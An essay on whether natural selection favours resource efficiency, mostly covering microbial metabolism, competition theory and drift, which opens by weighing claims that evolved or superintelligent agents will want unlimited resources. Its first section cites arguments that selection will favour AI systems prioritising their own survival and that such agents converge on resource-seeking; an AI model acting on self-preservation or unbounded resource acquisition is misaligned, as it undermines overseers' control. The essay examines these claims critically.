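# Does natural selection favour efficiency, and must evolved or superintelligent agents want ever more resources?

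## What efficiency means and what the argument claims

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when its members differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and pass those differences on to their offspring. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858 to explain how living things come to suit their surroundings. It doesn't require genes or living bodies, and later theorists have applied it to languages, customs and computer programs. The central quantity is fitness, the number of descendants that a member of a given type can expect to leave. A type's fitness matters only relative to that of rival types.

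Many people draw a conclusion from this about resources, meaning food, land, energy, money and whatever else an agent can use up or put to work. Resources are scarce, the thought goes, so waste is fatal. Whatever comes out of a long contest must be good at getting resources and will want more of them, and a machine cleverer than any human will be the same. In steps:

1. Natural selection favours efficient designs.
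2. Efficient designers win resources from inefficient ones.
3. So evolved agents come to want resources without limit.
4. So superintelligent agents, which far exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual field, will want resources without limit too.

Step 1 has support from Darwin, who suspected in *The Origin of Species* (1859) that selection is "continually trying to economise" every part of an organism, so that once a structure becomes less useful, the organism benefits from a smaller version. The evidence against a general rule comes from microbes such as fermenting yeast, which prosper despite getting little energy from each unit of sugar, from useless features that selection has never removed, and from the peacock's train. As Stoelhorst (2019) points out in *Generalized Darwinism, the nature of selection and market efficiency*, Darwin explained traits like the train, which are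 wasteful for survival, by sexual selection, which arises from differences in success at getting mates. Organisms also alter their surroundings, as birds do when they build nests, and this may change which designs do well. Biologists call this niche construction, and Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque (2022), in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, describe a heated dispute over whether it is an evolutionary process in its own right or only a cause of such processes.

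At least one large historical case supports step 2, that efficient designers win resources. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* recounts that farmers got more food from a given piece of land than foragers did, so they grew more numerous and tended to win when the two fought over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed. Early farmers were also hungrier and sicker than foragers, so the design that won the land did little for the people who lived by it. Experiments on microbes that compete for the same sugar test step 2 more directly.

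Step 3 moves from what creatures do to what they want. The relevant evidence is about where motives such as hunger and the wish for esteem came from, and what people pursue once they have plenty. The economist Robin Hanson defends a strong claim related to this step. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he concedes that present human values are a "big mess of opaque habits and desires", but predicts that with enough further selection our descendants will know, directly and abstractly, that they value having more descendants. They would then value resources as a means to that end. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* emphasises how far humans are from that condition. Sex is pleasurable even when it cannot produce offspring, and people invented condoms to prevent it from doing so.

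People reach step 4 in two ways, one of which relies on evolution. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will undergo selection and that selection will favour the selfish ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had similarly remarked some years earlier that if developers program such systems badly, selection "will favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". Boudry and Friederich quote him in *The Selfish Machine?* and reply that an evolutionary process can be more or less Darwinian, and that intelligent direction makes it less so. They set aside the other argument, which does not depend on evolution. Bostrom (2012) makes it in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he defends instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, including resources.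 If that thesis is right, superintelligent agents might seek resources even if steps 1 to 3 are all false.

### Three senses of "efficient"

The argument is appealing partly because it shifts between meanings of "efficient". The word can mean high yield, which is producing a lot (of offspring, biomass or usable energy) per unit of resource consumed. It can mean a high rate, which is producing a lot per hour or per year, however many resources that takes. It can also mean having no useless parts.

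Suppose two cells each have 100 units of sugar. One turns the sugar into ten offspring over ten hours, and the other turns it into four offspring in two hours. The slow cell has two and a half times the yield, but the fast cell has twice the rate. Which one is more efficient depends on whether sugar or time is in short supply.

Having no useless parts is also different from having a high yield. A racing car has no parts that don't help it win, but it burns a lot of fuel. Darwin's remark about economy and Assadi's observation that whales and dolphins no longer have feet concern useless parts rather than yield. The farmers who displaced the foragers did have a higher yield, at least per acre. From here on, "efficiency" without a qualifier means yield.

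### What selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions:

- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- **Differences in fitness.** Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
- **Heredity.** Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

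While all three hold, the population evolves.

Lewontin deliberately left scarcity off the list. Malthus's essay on overpopulation led Darwin to his theory, but competition for something in short supply is, in Lewontin's words, "not integral to the argument". If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can eat and one divides sooner than the other, they still undergo selection, though neither would gain anything by using food sparingly.

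Natural selection also works on things that want nothing, such as RNA. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues got bare RNA molecules to evolve in a test tube, given only raw materials and a copying enzyme. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders copying, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. At those speeds, a mutant that starts as 1% of the RNA in the treated mixture makes up half of it after about 26 minutes, while in the untreated mixture it stays at 1%.

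Philosophers have found cases that the three conditions do not fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes one from Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which two variants leave the same average number of offspring but one breeds twice as fast. If fitness means offspring per parent, the two are equally fit, yet the faster one spreads. Other populations meet all three conditions but do not change, because selection holds several variants in balance. The first case is harder to square with the expectation that selection rewards thrift, since the faster variant's whole advantage comes from breeding sooner.

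### Why only relative fitness counts

The replicator equation puts the process into mathematical form. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, consider a very large population made up of several types. Write xᵢ for the share of the population that belongs to type i, fᵢ for the fitness of that type (here a growth rate), and f̄ for the average fitness of the whole population. Then:

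dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

In words, a type's share grows in proportion to the gap between its own fitness and the average. Adding the same amount to every type's fitness doesn't alter how the shares change. The equation has no term for resources, so food, waste and effort can affect the shares only by changing the gap.

A small difference in growth rate can turn a rare type into the large majority within 100 generations. If one type multiplies 10% more per generation than its only rival and starts as 1% of the population, the ratio between them starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 each generation. The two types are equally common after t generations, where 1.1 to the power t equals 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48. After about 48 more generations, the faster type makes up 99% of the population.

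The faster type can take over even if it eats much more. Suppose each thrifty individual leaves 2 offspring and eats 1 unit of food per offspring, while each individual of the faster type leaves 2.2 and eats 5 units per offspring. As long as the food lasts, the faster type still reaches half of the population in 48 generations, and average consumption per head rises from about 2.1 units to 6.5. A type's share can also grow while its numbers fall. If the thrifty type leaves 0.9 offspring per individual and the faster type leaves 0.99, the ratio is still 1.1 and the faster type again reaches half of the population in 48 generations, but by then the population has shrunk to about an eightieth of its original size.

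The proviso about food matters because the replicator equation tracks only each type's share of the population, not the population's size. Geritz (2011), in lecture notes, calls this the equation's greatest weakness, since crowding also regulates many populations. Once food runs short, a glutton that draws on a private store bears the harm of its overeating itself, but one that eats from a common pool shifts much of that harm onto its thrifty neighbours and may keep its lead.

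### Evolutionarily stable strategies

When animals share a resource, each one's success depends on how the others behave. In a hypothetical example, animals meet in pairs over a patch of food, and each either sips or gulps. The numbers show each animal's payoff from the meeting, measured in offspring.

| | Partner sips | Partner gulps |
|---|---|---|
| A sipper gets | 3 | 1 |
| A gulper gets | 4 | 2 |

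If a share x of the population gulps, a gulper gets 4 − 2x on average and a sipper gets 3 − 2x. A gulper always gets one more than a sipper, so gulpers spread until no sippers are left. As they spread, the average over the whole population, 3 − x, falls from 3 to 2. Everyone ends up worse off than in a population of sippers, and a lone sipper could not bring sipping back, because it would get 1 while the gulpers around it got 2.

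Gulping is an evolutionarily stable strategy: a way of behaving that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the exact test. Write E(a, b) for what strategy a earns against strategy b. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if every alternative a meets two conditions:

- E(a, s) ≤ E(s, s), so that no invader does better against the established strategy than that strategy does against itself.
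- If the two are equal, E(a, a) < E(s, a), so that the invader does worse against its own kind than the established strategy does against the invader.

Gulping passes, because 1 is less than 2. Sipping fails, because a gulper among sippers gets 4 and they get 3.

A population can have more than one stable strategy. Suppose sippers learn to drive gulpers off part of the food, so that a gulper who meets a sipper gets only 2.5. Sipping is then stable too. Sippers persist as long as gulpers make up less than a third of the population, but above a third the gulpers take over. Which behaviour an observer finds will depend on the population's starting mix, and a stable behaviour need not be the best available, even for the animals that practise it.

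### Using resources and wanting them

Step 3 is a claim about motives, and an organism's consumption alone is poor evidence of its motives. The gluttons and gulpers use a lot of food, but the arithmetic is the same whether they crave it or feel nothing. A furnace, for example, uses coal without wanting it.

Agents that want things can want resources as a means or for their own sake. An engineer wants steel to build a bridge and has no use for more once the bridge is built. Her goal is satiable, meaning that a limited quantity of resources satisfies it fully or almost fully. A miser wants gold for its own sake, without limit. An agent can also want resources without limit as a means, if the goal they serve is open-ended. Hanson's future people, who want as many descendants as they can have, would always have a use for another planet. An agent is resource-maximising if it wants more resources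 without limit, for either reason.

Refuting step 1 would remove one reason to believe step 3, but would not show that step 3 is false. Even if selection often favours waste, it does not follow that evolved agents want little. A wasteful creature may well use more than a thrifty one, because it needs more to do the same job. In the example, the glutton ate 11 units in its lifetime and its thrifty rival ate 2. If creatures want what they need, waste could make them want more.

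Some things people want, such as beauty, honour and being remembered, seem to have little to do with need. A want of this sort, for something other than material usefulness, is called a non-utilitarian motive. The term is unrelated to utilitarian ethics, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Non-utilitarian motives count against the idea that selection leaves creatures caring only about what is useful, but the resources needed to satisfy them vary widely. Someone who wants to hear birdsong in the morning needs far less than someone who wants a palace grander than the king of Spain's.

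## When competition rewards speed and when it rewards thrift

Baker's yeast is a counterexample to step 1, the claim that natural selection favours efficient designs. Yeast can use the sugar glucose to make ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, by either respiration or fermentation. Respiration uses oxygen to break the sugar down completely into carbon dioxide and water. Fermentation needs no oxygen, but it breaks the sugar down only partway and leaves much of the energy in ethanol, the alcohol in beer. Pfeiffer and Morley (2014), in *An evolutionary perspective on the Crabtree effect*, put the yield in baker's yeast at about 18 ATP per glucose for respiration and 2 for fermentation. Yet when sugar is plentiful, baker's yeast and many of its relatives ferment even if they have plenty of oxygen. Biologists call this the Crabtree effect.

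When yeast grows slowly on a limited supply of glucose, it turns each gram into about half a gram of yeast. If the experimenter supplies glucose faster, the yeast grows faster, but at some point it begins to ferment, which wastes sugar and lowers the yield to less than 0.2 grams. Oxygen uptake stops rising at the same point, which suggests that respiration has reached its limit. The enzymes for respiration take a lot of resources to build, and they need space on the cell's limited membranes. When there is more sugar than they can respire, some yeasts ferment the surplus and others leave it alone.

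### The race for shared sugar

Fermenting the surplus produces ATP faster but yields less ATP per glucose. In an invented example, a fermenting cell takes in 10 glucose an hour and makes 20 ATP, while a respiring cell takes in 1 glucose an hour and makes 18 ATP. In a large flask where all the cells draw on the same sugar, the fermenter makes 11% more ATP per hour, and if growth rises with ATP production, its type spreads. If each cell instead has its own store of 100 glucose, the fermenter makes 200 ATP in ten hours and then starves, while the respirer makes 1,800 over a hundred hours.

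In the flask, a cell that respires is at a disadvantage because it consumes food slowly and other cells eat whatever it leaves. Pfeiffer and Morley point out that high yield is good for the population but bad for the individual cell. Chu (2015), in *In silico evolution of diauxic growth*, found the same pattern in a computer simulation. When simulated cells competed for the same nutrients, they evolved to take up nutrients faster but turned less of them into growth, partly because the machinery for rapid uptake uses energy.

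Other biologists think that yeast ferments because ethanol is a weapon. It poisons many microbes at concentrations that yeast tolerates, so a yeast that quickly turns the sugar in a fruit into ethanol may kill off its rivals and then consume the ethanol at leisure. Pfeiffer and Morley give several reasons to doubt that this is the main explanation:

- Laboratories and breweries have long grown yeast with no other microbes to poison. If fermentation were useful only as a weapon, those yeasts should have lost it, and a few mutations would be enough. Pfeiffer and Morley know of no case in which they did.
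- Yeast already makes ethanol when there is less than a gram of glucose per litre. Ethanol usually becomes toxic at several grams per litre, which so little sugar cannot produce.
- Tumour cells and many bacteria make a similar switch to low-yield metabolism, and their waste products are often less poisonous.

*Coevolution with bacteria drives the evolution of aerobic fermentation in Lachancea kluyveri* (Zhou, Swamy and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that supports the weapon account. The researchers took a yeast that ferments only weakly in the presence of oxygen and grew three populations with bacteria and three without for about 960 generations. Every 160 generations they replaced the bacteria with a species that tolerated more ethanol. The yeasts that had evolved alongside bacteria made the most ethanol and could wipe out a test bacterium in 16 to 29 hours, compared with 56 to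 60 for the others. When the bacteria began to die, 40% of the sugar was still there, so they had not simply starved. The result hardest to reconcile with the speed account is that these heavy fermenters grew more slowly on glucose than their ancestor when oxygen was ample. However, they grew faster than the ancestor in conditions that let them consume their ethanol afterwards, and also without oxygen, when they could only ferment.

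That is good evidence that bacteria can drive a yeast towards fermentation, but it comes from one species. The populations without bacteria also evolved to make more ethanol than their ancestor, which poisoning bacteria cannot explain. Pfeiffer and Morley accept that the toxicity of ethanol may have added to an advantage that cells already had from speed. The dispute makes little difference to step 1, because selection favoured cells that got less energy out of each glucose molecule whether the benefit was speed or poison.

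### Flasks and droplets

A direct test needs two strains that differ in little besides how they use sugar. Pfeiffer and Morley note that removing some of the proteins that carry glucose into the cell is enough to turn baker's yeast into a strain that does not ferment in oxygen. In *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast*, MacLean and Gudelj (2006) set up a competition between two genetically matched yeasts, one that used glucose efficiently and one that used it wastefully. The strains either coexisted or one drove out the other, depending on how conditions varied in space and over time. The wasteful strain therefore does not always take over completely when the two share sugar.

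To see whether evolution would raise yield by itself, experimenters had to stop cells from taking each other's food. In *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013) did this with droplets of nutrient broth suspended in oil. Each occupied droplet starts with a single cell of *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium that makes lactic acid. The cell and its descendants eat all the sugar in their droplet, which no other cells can reach. The experimenter then breaks the droplets, mixes the cells, and puts a sample of them into new droplets, one cell per droplet.

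Suppose a fast cell turns the sugar in its droplet into 20 offspring in one day, and a slow cell turns the same amount into 30 offspring in two days. If the experimenter waits two days before mixing the droplets, the fast cell gains nothing by finishing early, and the slow type rises from half of the population to 60%.

The bacteria did evolve higher yields, and they grew more slowly as a result. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* (Rabbers, van Heerden and colleagues, 2015) reports that a single mutation in the main glucose transporter slowed the intake of sugar. The cells became smaller and switched from making lactic acid, which yields about 2 ATP per glucose, to making a mixture of products, which yields about 3. When the experimenters put the high-yield mutant back into a shared flask, fast-growing, wasteful cells evolved from it again.

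McCully, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes*, compared the two conditions. They mixed ordinary *Lactococcus* with a strain that lacks the gene for the lactic acid route and so always gets about 3 ATP per glucose. The thrifty strain started at about 80% of the mixture. In a shared flask it fell to less than 0.003% within two transfers to fresh broth, while in droplets it had reached 99.33% by the fourth transfer. The only difference was whether the two strains had to share the sugar. In the flask the inefficient strain won, which is the reverse of step 2 of the argument, that efficient designers win resources from inefficient ones.

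Selection in droplets does not always produce thrift, however. In *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which wastes sugar by turning part of it into acetate even when it has the oxygen to respire. After 53 rounds in droplets, they examined 90 colonies and found no shift from making acetate towards respiration. They took one strain through another 25 rounds, and all 15 descendants they tested still made acetate.

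The cells had evolved to be smaller. The most closely studied strain had 11% less volume per cell and produced 23% more cells from the same glucose, while its total biomass rose by only 9 to 13%. Part of the biomass gain came from the repair of a known defect in the laboratory strain. The droplets had selected for the number of living offspring, and a cell can produce more offspring from the same glucose if each one is smaller. Releasing acetate was also less wasteful than it looks, since *E. coli* eats the acetate once the glucose is gone, which *Lactococcus* cannot do with its own waste product. Cells shrink as they switch to acetate, on which they grow more slowly, so they can divide without first doubling in size. In Rabbers and colleagues' mathematical model of the cycle, a cell that first turns some of its glucose into acetate has a higher fitness than one that respires all of it.

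Yeast behaved more like *Lactococcus*. Pfeiffer and Morley pointed out in 2014 that nobody had yet selected yeast for yield, and predicted that such selection would make it lose fermentation. Bangalore Govindaraju (2026), in *Microbial Growth in Microcompartments*, examined yeast mutants isolated from droplets and found that they made more biomass and less ethanol from each unit of glucose. Several had mutations in an enzyme that carries out the first step of breaking down glucose. Putting those mutations into the parent strain and a second laboratory strain also raised the yield and cut the ethanol. This strongly supports the speed account, because the yeast fermented less once fermenting faster than its neighbours no longer brought it extra sugar.

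### Where speed and yield go together

All of this depends on a trade-off between rate and yield, and some microbes in some conditions don't face one. In *Metabolic enzyme cost explains variable trade-offs between microbial growth rate and yield* (2018), Wortel, Noor and colleagues calculated the growth rate and yield of hundreds of possible ways for *E. coli* to run its metabolism. A high-yield pathway processes less sugar for the same growth, so the cell needs less enzyme. But the pathway also leaves less energy to drive its reactions forward, so they go slowly unless the cell makes more enzyme.

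With plenty of oxygen, the first effect was strong enough that the fastest metabolism in the model had 84% of the highest possible yield, and Wortel and colleagues concluded that there was almost no trade-off. When oxygen was short, wasteful pathways allowed growth two to three times as fast as thrifty ones. The model does not fully describe *E. coli*, since it predicts that the fastest growers in ample oxygen make no acetate, and real ones do.

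Near starvation, speed and yield even rise together. Lipson (2015), in *The complex relationship between microbial growth rate and yield and its implications*, attributes this to the energy cells use to stay alive. For example, if a cell needs 10 units of sugar to build a daughter and burns 1 unit an hour on upkeep, it uses 12 units when it divides after 2 hours, but 30 when scarce food delays division to 20 hours. Lipson suggests that yield first rises with growth rate, as upkeep takes a smaller share of the food, and then falls once food is plentiful enough for rapid but wasteful growth.

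Yeast strains show a trade-off between speed and thrift in some conditions but not others. *"Ant" and "Grasshopper" Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* found that strains that consumed glucose faster had lower yields in broths with 0.25% and 1% glucose, with a strong correlation of −0.74. The correlation disappeared when the researchers included a much richer broth. A later survey, *Niche-driven evolution of metabolic and life-history strategies in natural and domesticated populations*, found no trade-off among a wider range of strains in 15% glucose. The trade-off seems to come from the choice between respiration and fermentation, and nearly all the strains mainly ferment at that concentration.

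A competitor that has both the fastest growth and the highest yield wins whether competition rewards speed or thrift. McCully and colleagues also grew four strains together, including an *E. coli* with both the highest growth rate and the highest yield. It dominated in both the shared flask and the droplets, though all four strains survived only in the droplets.

### Living on very little

The flasks in these experiments start full of sugar and end empty. In a lake or a patch of soil, the supply may instead be small and steady, and a different quality decides who wins. The ecologist David Tilman set out the rule in *Resource Competition and Community Structure* (1982). Suppose that a population's growth rate rises with the resource level R, steeply at first and then more slowly towards a maximum r. Let K be the level at which growth reaches half of that maximum, and let m be the rate at which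 individuals die or wash away. Then:

growth rate = rR / (K + R)

The population stops changing when growth equals losses. Setting rR / (K + R) equal to m and solving for R gives the level at which that happens, which Tilman called R*:

R* = mK / (r − m)

R* is the lowest resource level at which a population can sustain itself. The population grows and eats the resource down when the level is above R*, and shrinks when the level is below it. If a resident has brought the resource down to its own R*, a newcomer with a lower R* can still grow. The newcomer then eats the resource down further, and the resident dies out. So when several types compete for one limiting resource at a steady supply, the type with the lowest R* wins.

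In a hypothetical example, type A grows fast but needs a lot of food around it (r = 1, K = 10). Type B has half the maximum growth rate but copes better when food is scarce (r = 0.5, K = 2).

| | R* when m = 0.1 | R* when m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Type B | 0.5 | 8.0 |

When few individuals die, B wins, because it can live on less than half of what A needs. When many die, A wins, because B barely replaces its losses even at top speed. The two are evenly matched at m = 0.375. A harsh environment can thus favour the fast type even though food is limited, if the harshness comes from a high death rate rather than a shortage of food.

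Yield does not appear in the formula. Suppose B turns each unit of resource into 1 individual and A turns it into only 0.1. In a tank with a steady through-flow and 100 units of resource in the incoming water, a population removes 100 minus R* units and settles at that amount multiplied by its yield. At m = 0.4, B alone would number 92 and A alone only about 9. A still displaces B, and the tank ends up with about a tenth of the population it could have held.

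Yield can still matter through r, since growth rate is yield multiplied by the rate of intake. If B doubled its yield without slowing its intake, its r would rise from 0.5 to 1, and its R* at m = 0.4 would fall from 8 to 1.3. This may be why long-run experiments with slow, steady supplies have tended to produce thriftier microbes. *Evolutionary pressures on microbial metabolic strategies in the chemostat* reports that yeast and *E. coli* that evolved in such conditions switched from mixed metabolism to full respiration, and their yields rose. In a case reviewed by Rabbers and colleagues (2015), the gain came from better intake. Over 200 generations of slow growth, yeast evolved transporters that could pick up glucose at lower concentrations, and less and less sugar remained in the water.

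### Trunks and roots

Plants in a crowd compete for light, and much of the material they use to do so makes no sugar. A tree trunk, for example, is mostly wood, and its main use is to lift leaves above those of neighbouring trees. The forest as a whole receives the same sunlight whether its canopy is two metres high or forty.

Suppose two plants share light worth 100 units of growth. If they are the same height, each gets 50. If one is taller, it gets 80 and the other gets 20, but growing a tall trunk uses 20 units. Two short plants keep 50 each. If one grows tall, it keeps 60 and its neighbour keeps 20. The neighbour then does better to grow tall too, which leaves both with 30. Tallness is the evolutionarily stable strategy, as gulping was among the sippers and gulpers, even though two tall plants keep 40% less growth than two short ones.

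*Plant Height and Evolutionary Games* (Falster and Westoby, 2003) reviews detailed models of the contest among plants to outgrow their neighbours for light. The contest lowers total output, but it can settle at a finite height even when only relative height counts, because each further metre of trunk takes more resources to build and maintain, and beyond some height the extra light no longer makes up for them. Farmers have benefited from reducing this competition. The short wheat varieties of the 1960s put less of their growth into stem and more into grain, although breeders chose them mainly because tall wheat falls over when heavily fertilised.

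Something similar may happen underground. A root adds to a plant's nitrogen supply if it takes nitrogen from a neighbour, but not if it takes nitrogen that the plant's other roots would have got anyway. Gersani and colleagues tested this on soybeans in *Tragedy of the Commons as a Result of Root Competition* (2001). Each plant either had its own compartment of soil or shared two compartments with a neighbour, so the amount of soil per plant was the same. The plants that shared soil grew 85% more root and produced less seed.

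Hess and de Kroon (2007) described a weakness of this design in *Effects of Rooting Volume and Nutrient Availability as an Alternative Explanation for Root Self/Non-Self Discrimination*. A plant that shared its soil could send roots through twice as much of it as a plant with its own compartment, and plants in bigger pots grow more root even when they are alone. The soybeans are therefore weaker evidence for wasteful contests than tree trunks, whose wood is easy to see and has little use outside the contest.

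### Maximum power

Fermenting yeast and tall trees suggest a more general idea, that selection favours whatever captures useful energy fastest. Alfred Lotka, a pioneer of mathematical ecology, proposed a version of it in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922). He argued that as long as some available energy goes unused, selection will favour organisms that capture more of it, and so will increase the total flow of energy through living things. Later writers called this the maximum power principle, where power means energy per unit of time.

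Odum and Pinkerton (1955), in *Time's Speed Regulator*, connected power to efficiency. Let e be the fraction of the incoming energy that an organism or machine turns into useful work. To raise e, it must hold back more of the energy that would otherwise drive the process along, so the process slows down. Lipson makes the same point about chemical reactions: one that captured all the energy available to it would have nothing left to push it forward, and would stop. In the simplest model, the speed of intake is proportional to 1 − e. Useful power is the speed of intake multiplied by the fraction captured:

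power ∝ e(1 − e)

This is zero when e is 0, because all the energy is wasted, and when e is 1, because nothing moves. The slope of the curve is 1 − 2e, so the peak is at e = 0.5, where the expression equals 0.25. At 90% efficiency it is only 0.09, which is 36% of the maximum. It is also 0.09 at 10% efficiency, so the model does not support the idea that more waste is always better.

The figure of one half comes from assuming that intake falls in a straight line as efficiency rises. If intake is proportional to (1 − e)², the peak moves to one third, and if it is proportional to the square root of 1 − e, the peak moves to two thirds. In all three cases, the most powerful design is below maximum efficiency. It isn't necessarily the fittest, though, because an animal that lives off a fixed private store has little use for power, and a population with a low R* can displace one that would grow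 much faster if food were plentiful.

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij applies the idea to the whole history of life in *The Evolution of Power* (2023). He argues that selection favours power because the more powerful party tends to win when organisms compete or when predators meet prey. He also argues that the most powerful organisms have become more powerful over time. A resting mammal, for example, uses several times as much energy as a lizard of the same weight. Most of that energy ends up as heat, but the mammal can stay active through a cold night. Colonists racing for empty territory might likewise gain by using up more resources to travel faster.

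Vermeij's trend concerns the most powerful organisms of each age, and many weaker ones can succeed alongside them. Mammals have not replaced bacteria, for example. Some seabed bacteria grow extremely slowly, and McCully and colleagues mention growth efficiency as a possible survival strategy there. An organism can also gain power without wasting more, because useful power is intake multiplied by efficiency. An animal can therefore gain power by digesting its food better as well as by eating more.

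### When thrift pays

Selection most clearly favours yield when the resource is private. *Public goods and metabolic strategies* (Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2016) calls a resource private when barriers or slow diffusion reserve a fixed quantity of it for one cell and its immediate offspring. A droplet reserves food in this way almost perfectly. Biofilms (layers of microbes stuck to a surface) and soil do so partly, because food moves through them slowly and daughter cells stay close to their mothers.

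Selection can favour thrift even when cells share their food. Suppose the fermenters and respirers described earlier live in pairs, with 100 glucose to each pair. Two respirers make 900 ATP each, and two fermenters make 100 each. In a mixed pair, the fermenter eats about 91 of the glucose and makes 182 ATP, while the respirer makes 164 from the remaining 9. But a cell paired with a fermenter still makes more ATP by respiring (164) than by fermenting (100), and a cell paired with a respirer makes much more by respiring (900 against 182). If all the pairs break up and mix once the sugar is gone, respirers will have left more offspring on average and will spread through the population, even though they make less ATP than their partners in mixed pairs.

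The advantage shrinks as more cells share each store, because one cell's slower use of sugar then does less to make the sugar last. At these rates, a lone respirer among fermenters does better by respiring than by fermenting if it shares the store with fewer than eight others, equally well with eight, and worse with nine or more.

Amado, Fernández and colleagues (2016), in *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model*, studied a more realistic version, in which cells reproduce and die, and groups split in two when they grow too large. They added a single efficient cell to a population of wasteful ones and recorded how often its descendants took over. Dividing the population into groups always widened the range of conditions in which the efficient type could succeed. They also report that in earlier models, where cells stayed in place and competed with their neighbours,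 thrifty cells won when resources were limited but lost to wasteful ones when resources were abundant, so staying in place is not enough for thrift to win.

Thrift can also spread when the neighbours who benefit are relatives. W. D. Hamilton showed in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour* (1964) that selection favours helping when rb > c. Here c is what the helper loses, b is what the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness (not Tilman's growth rate), roughly how much likelier than chance they are to share the genes behind the act. Identical clones have a relatedness of 1 and full siblings 1/2. A cell that respires when it could have fermented gives up 2 ATP an hour and leaves 9 glucose for its neighbours, who can make 18 ATP from it by fermentation. Selection then favours restraint if relatedness is above 1/9. If the neighbours respire the glucose, they make 162 ATP, and the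 threshold falls to 1/81.

These thresholds are somewhat generous to thrift because they treat ATP gained later as equal to ATP gained now. In a growing population, offspring born early have more time to reproduce. Relatives who stay together may also compete with each other for the next meal, which can cancel much of the benefit of leaving food for them now. The droplet experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter mixes the cells after each round and gives a thrifty cell's extra offspring fresh droplets to grow in.

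## Why selection leaves some waste in place

Fermentation wastes sugar but persists because cells that ferment outgrow or poison their rivals. Other waste persists without benefiting the organism. Darwin suspected that selection continually removes such waste, but it can do so only if the waste consistently affects which organisms reproduce.

### Random drift

Luck also affects who reproduces. A mouse with excellent genes may drown before it breeds. The share of a population that carries a gene variant therefore changes by chance from one generation to the next, even if the variant has no effect on fitness. Biologists call this random drift. It is stronger in small populations, just as the share of heads tends to be further from half in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand.

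The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, N. This is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one, if its numbers stayed constant and its members had equal chances of reproducing. N is usually much smaller than the actual population, partly because drift is very strong when numbers crash. A species that repeatedly numbers a million for nine generations and 1,000 in the tenth drifts about as much as a steady population of 9,900.

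According to *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), drift outweighs selection when a feature lowers fitness by less than about 1/N in organisms with one copy of each gene, such as bacteria, or 1/(2N) in those with two, such as mammals, where N is the effective population size. For example, a useless feature might lower fitness by one part in a million. In a mammal with an effective population of 10,000, the threshold is one in 20,000, fifty times that reduction, so selection cannot reliably remove the feature. In a bacterium with an effective population of 100 million, the threshold is one in 100 million, a hundredth of the reduction, so selection can remove it.

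Suppose that half the gene copies in each population are of the costly kind. Among the mammals, random drift typically moves that share by about 0.35 percentage points in a generation, while selection lowers it by 0.000025 percentage points. Because selection always pushes in the same direction and drift does not, the cumulative effect of selection would eventually exceed that of drift, but this would take about 200 million generations. Drift alone usually makes a variant universal or extinct long before then, after about 28,000 generations on average. Among the bacteria, the effect of selection exceeds that of drift after about 40,000 generations, whereas drift alone would take about 140 million to make a variant universal or extinct.

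The change from one regime to the other is abrupt. If a population contains M copies of a gene and a new mutation has a cost s, a standard formula gives the mutation's chance of spreading to the whole population, relative to that of a harmless mutation:

relative chance = 2Ms / (e^(2Ms) − 1)

| Cost, as a multiple of the threshold 1/M | Chance of spreading to everyone, relative to a harmless mutation |
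|---|---|
| 1/50 (the mammal) | 98% |
| 1/10 | 90% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.000004% |
| 100 (the bacterium) | effectively zero |

A thousand features that each reduce the mammal's fitness by one part in a million would together reduce it by 0.1%, twenty times the threshold. But mutations usually add or remove such features one at a time, and each change affects fitness too little for selection to control it.

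### What a gene costs

In *The bioenergetic costs of a gene* (2015), Lynch and Marinov worked out how much ATP cells use on their genes. A cell uses ATP to copy a gene's DNA, make RNA from it, and make protein from the RNA. Making the protein takes the most ATP. The average gene takes up a smaller share of the energy budget in larger cells.

Figures in *The Costs of Cellular Features* allow a rough estimate of the energy an average gene uses in *E. coli*. Building one cell takes about 30 billion ATP. An average gene has about 1,700 protein molecules in the cell, each made of some 330 amino acids, and each amino acid takes about 30 ATP. The gene's proteins therefore take about 17 million ATP, or 0.06% of the cell's total, which lowers fitness by about 0.04%. If the effective population is 40 million, this loss is more than 10,000 times the threshold for selection to act, so selection should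 quickly remove a useless extra gene.

Larger organisms can carry more waste before selection acts against it. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* (Schavemaker and Lynch, 2025) reports that duplicating a gene uses enough energy for selection to oppose it in *E. coli* and yeast, but that many genes could be duplicated without such opposition in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the plant *Arabidopsis*.

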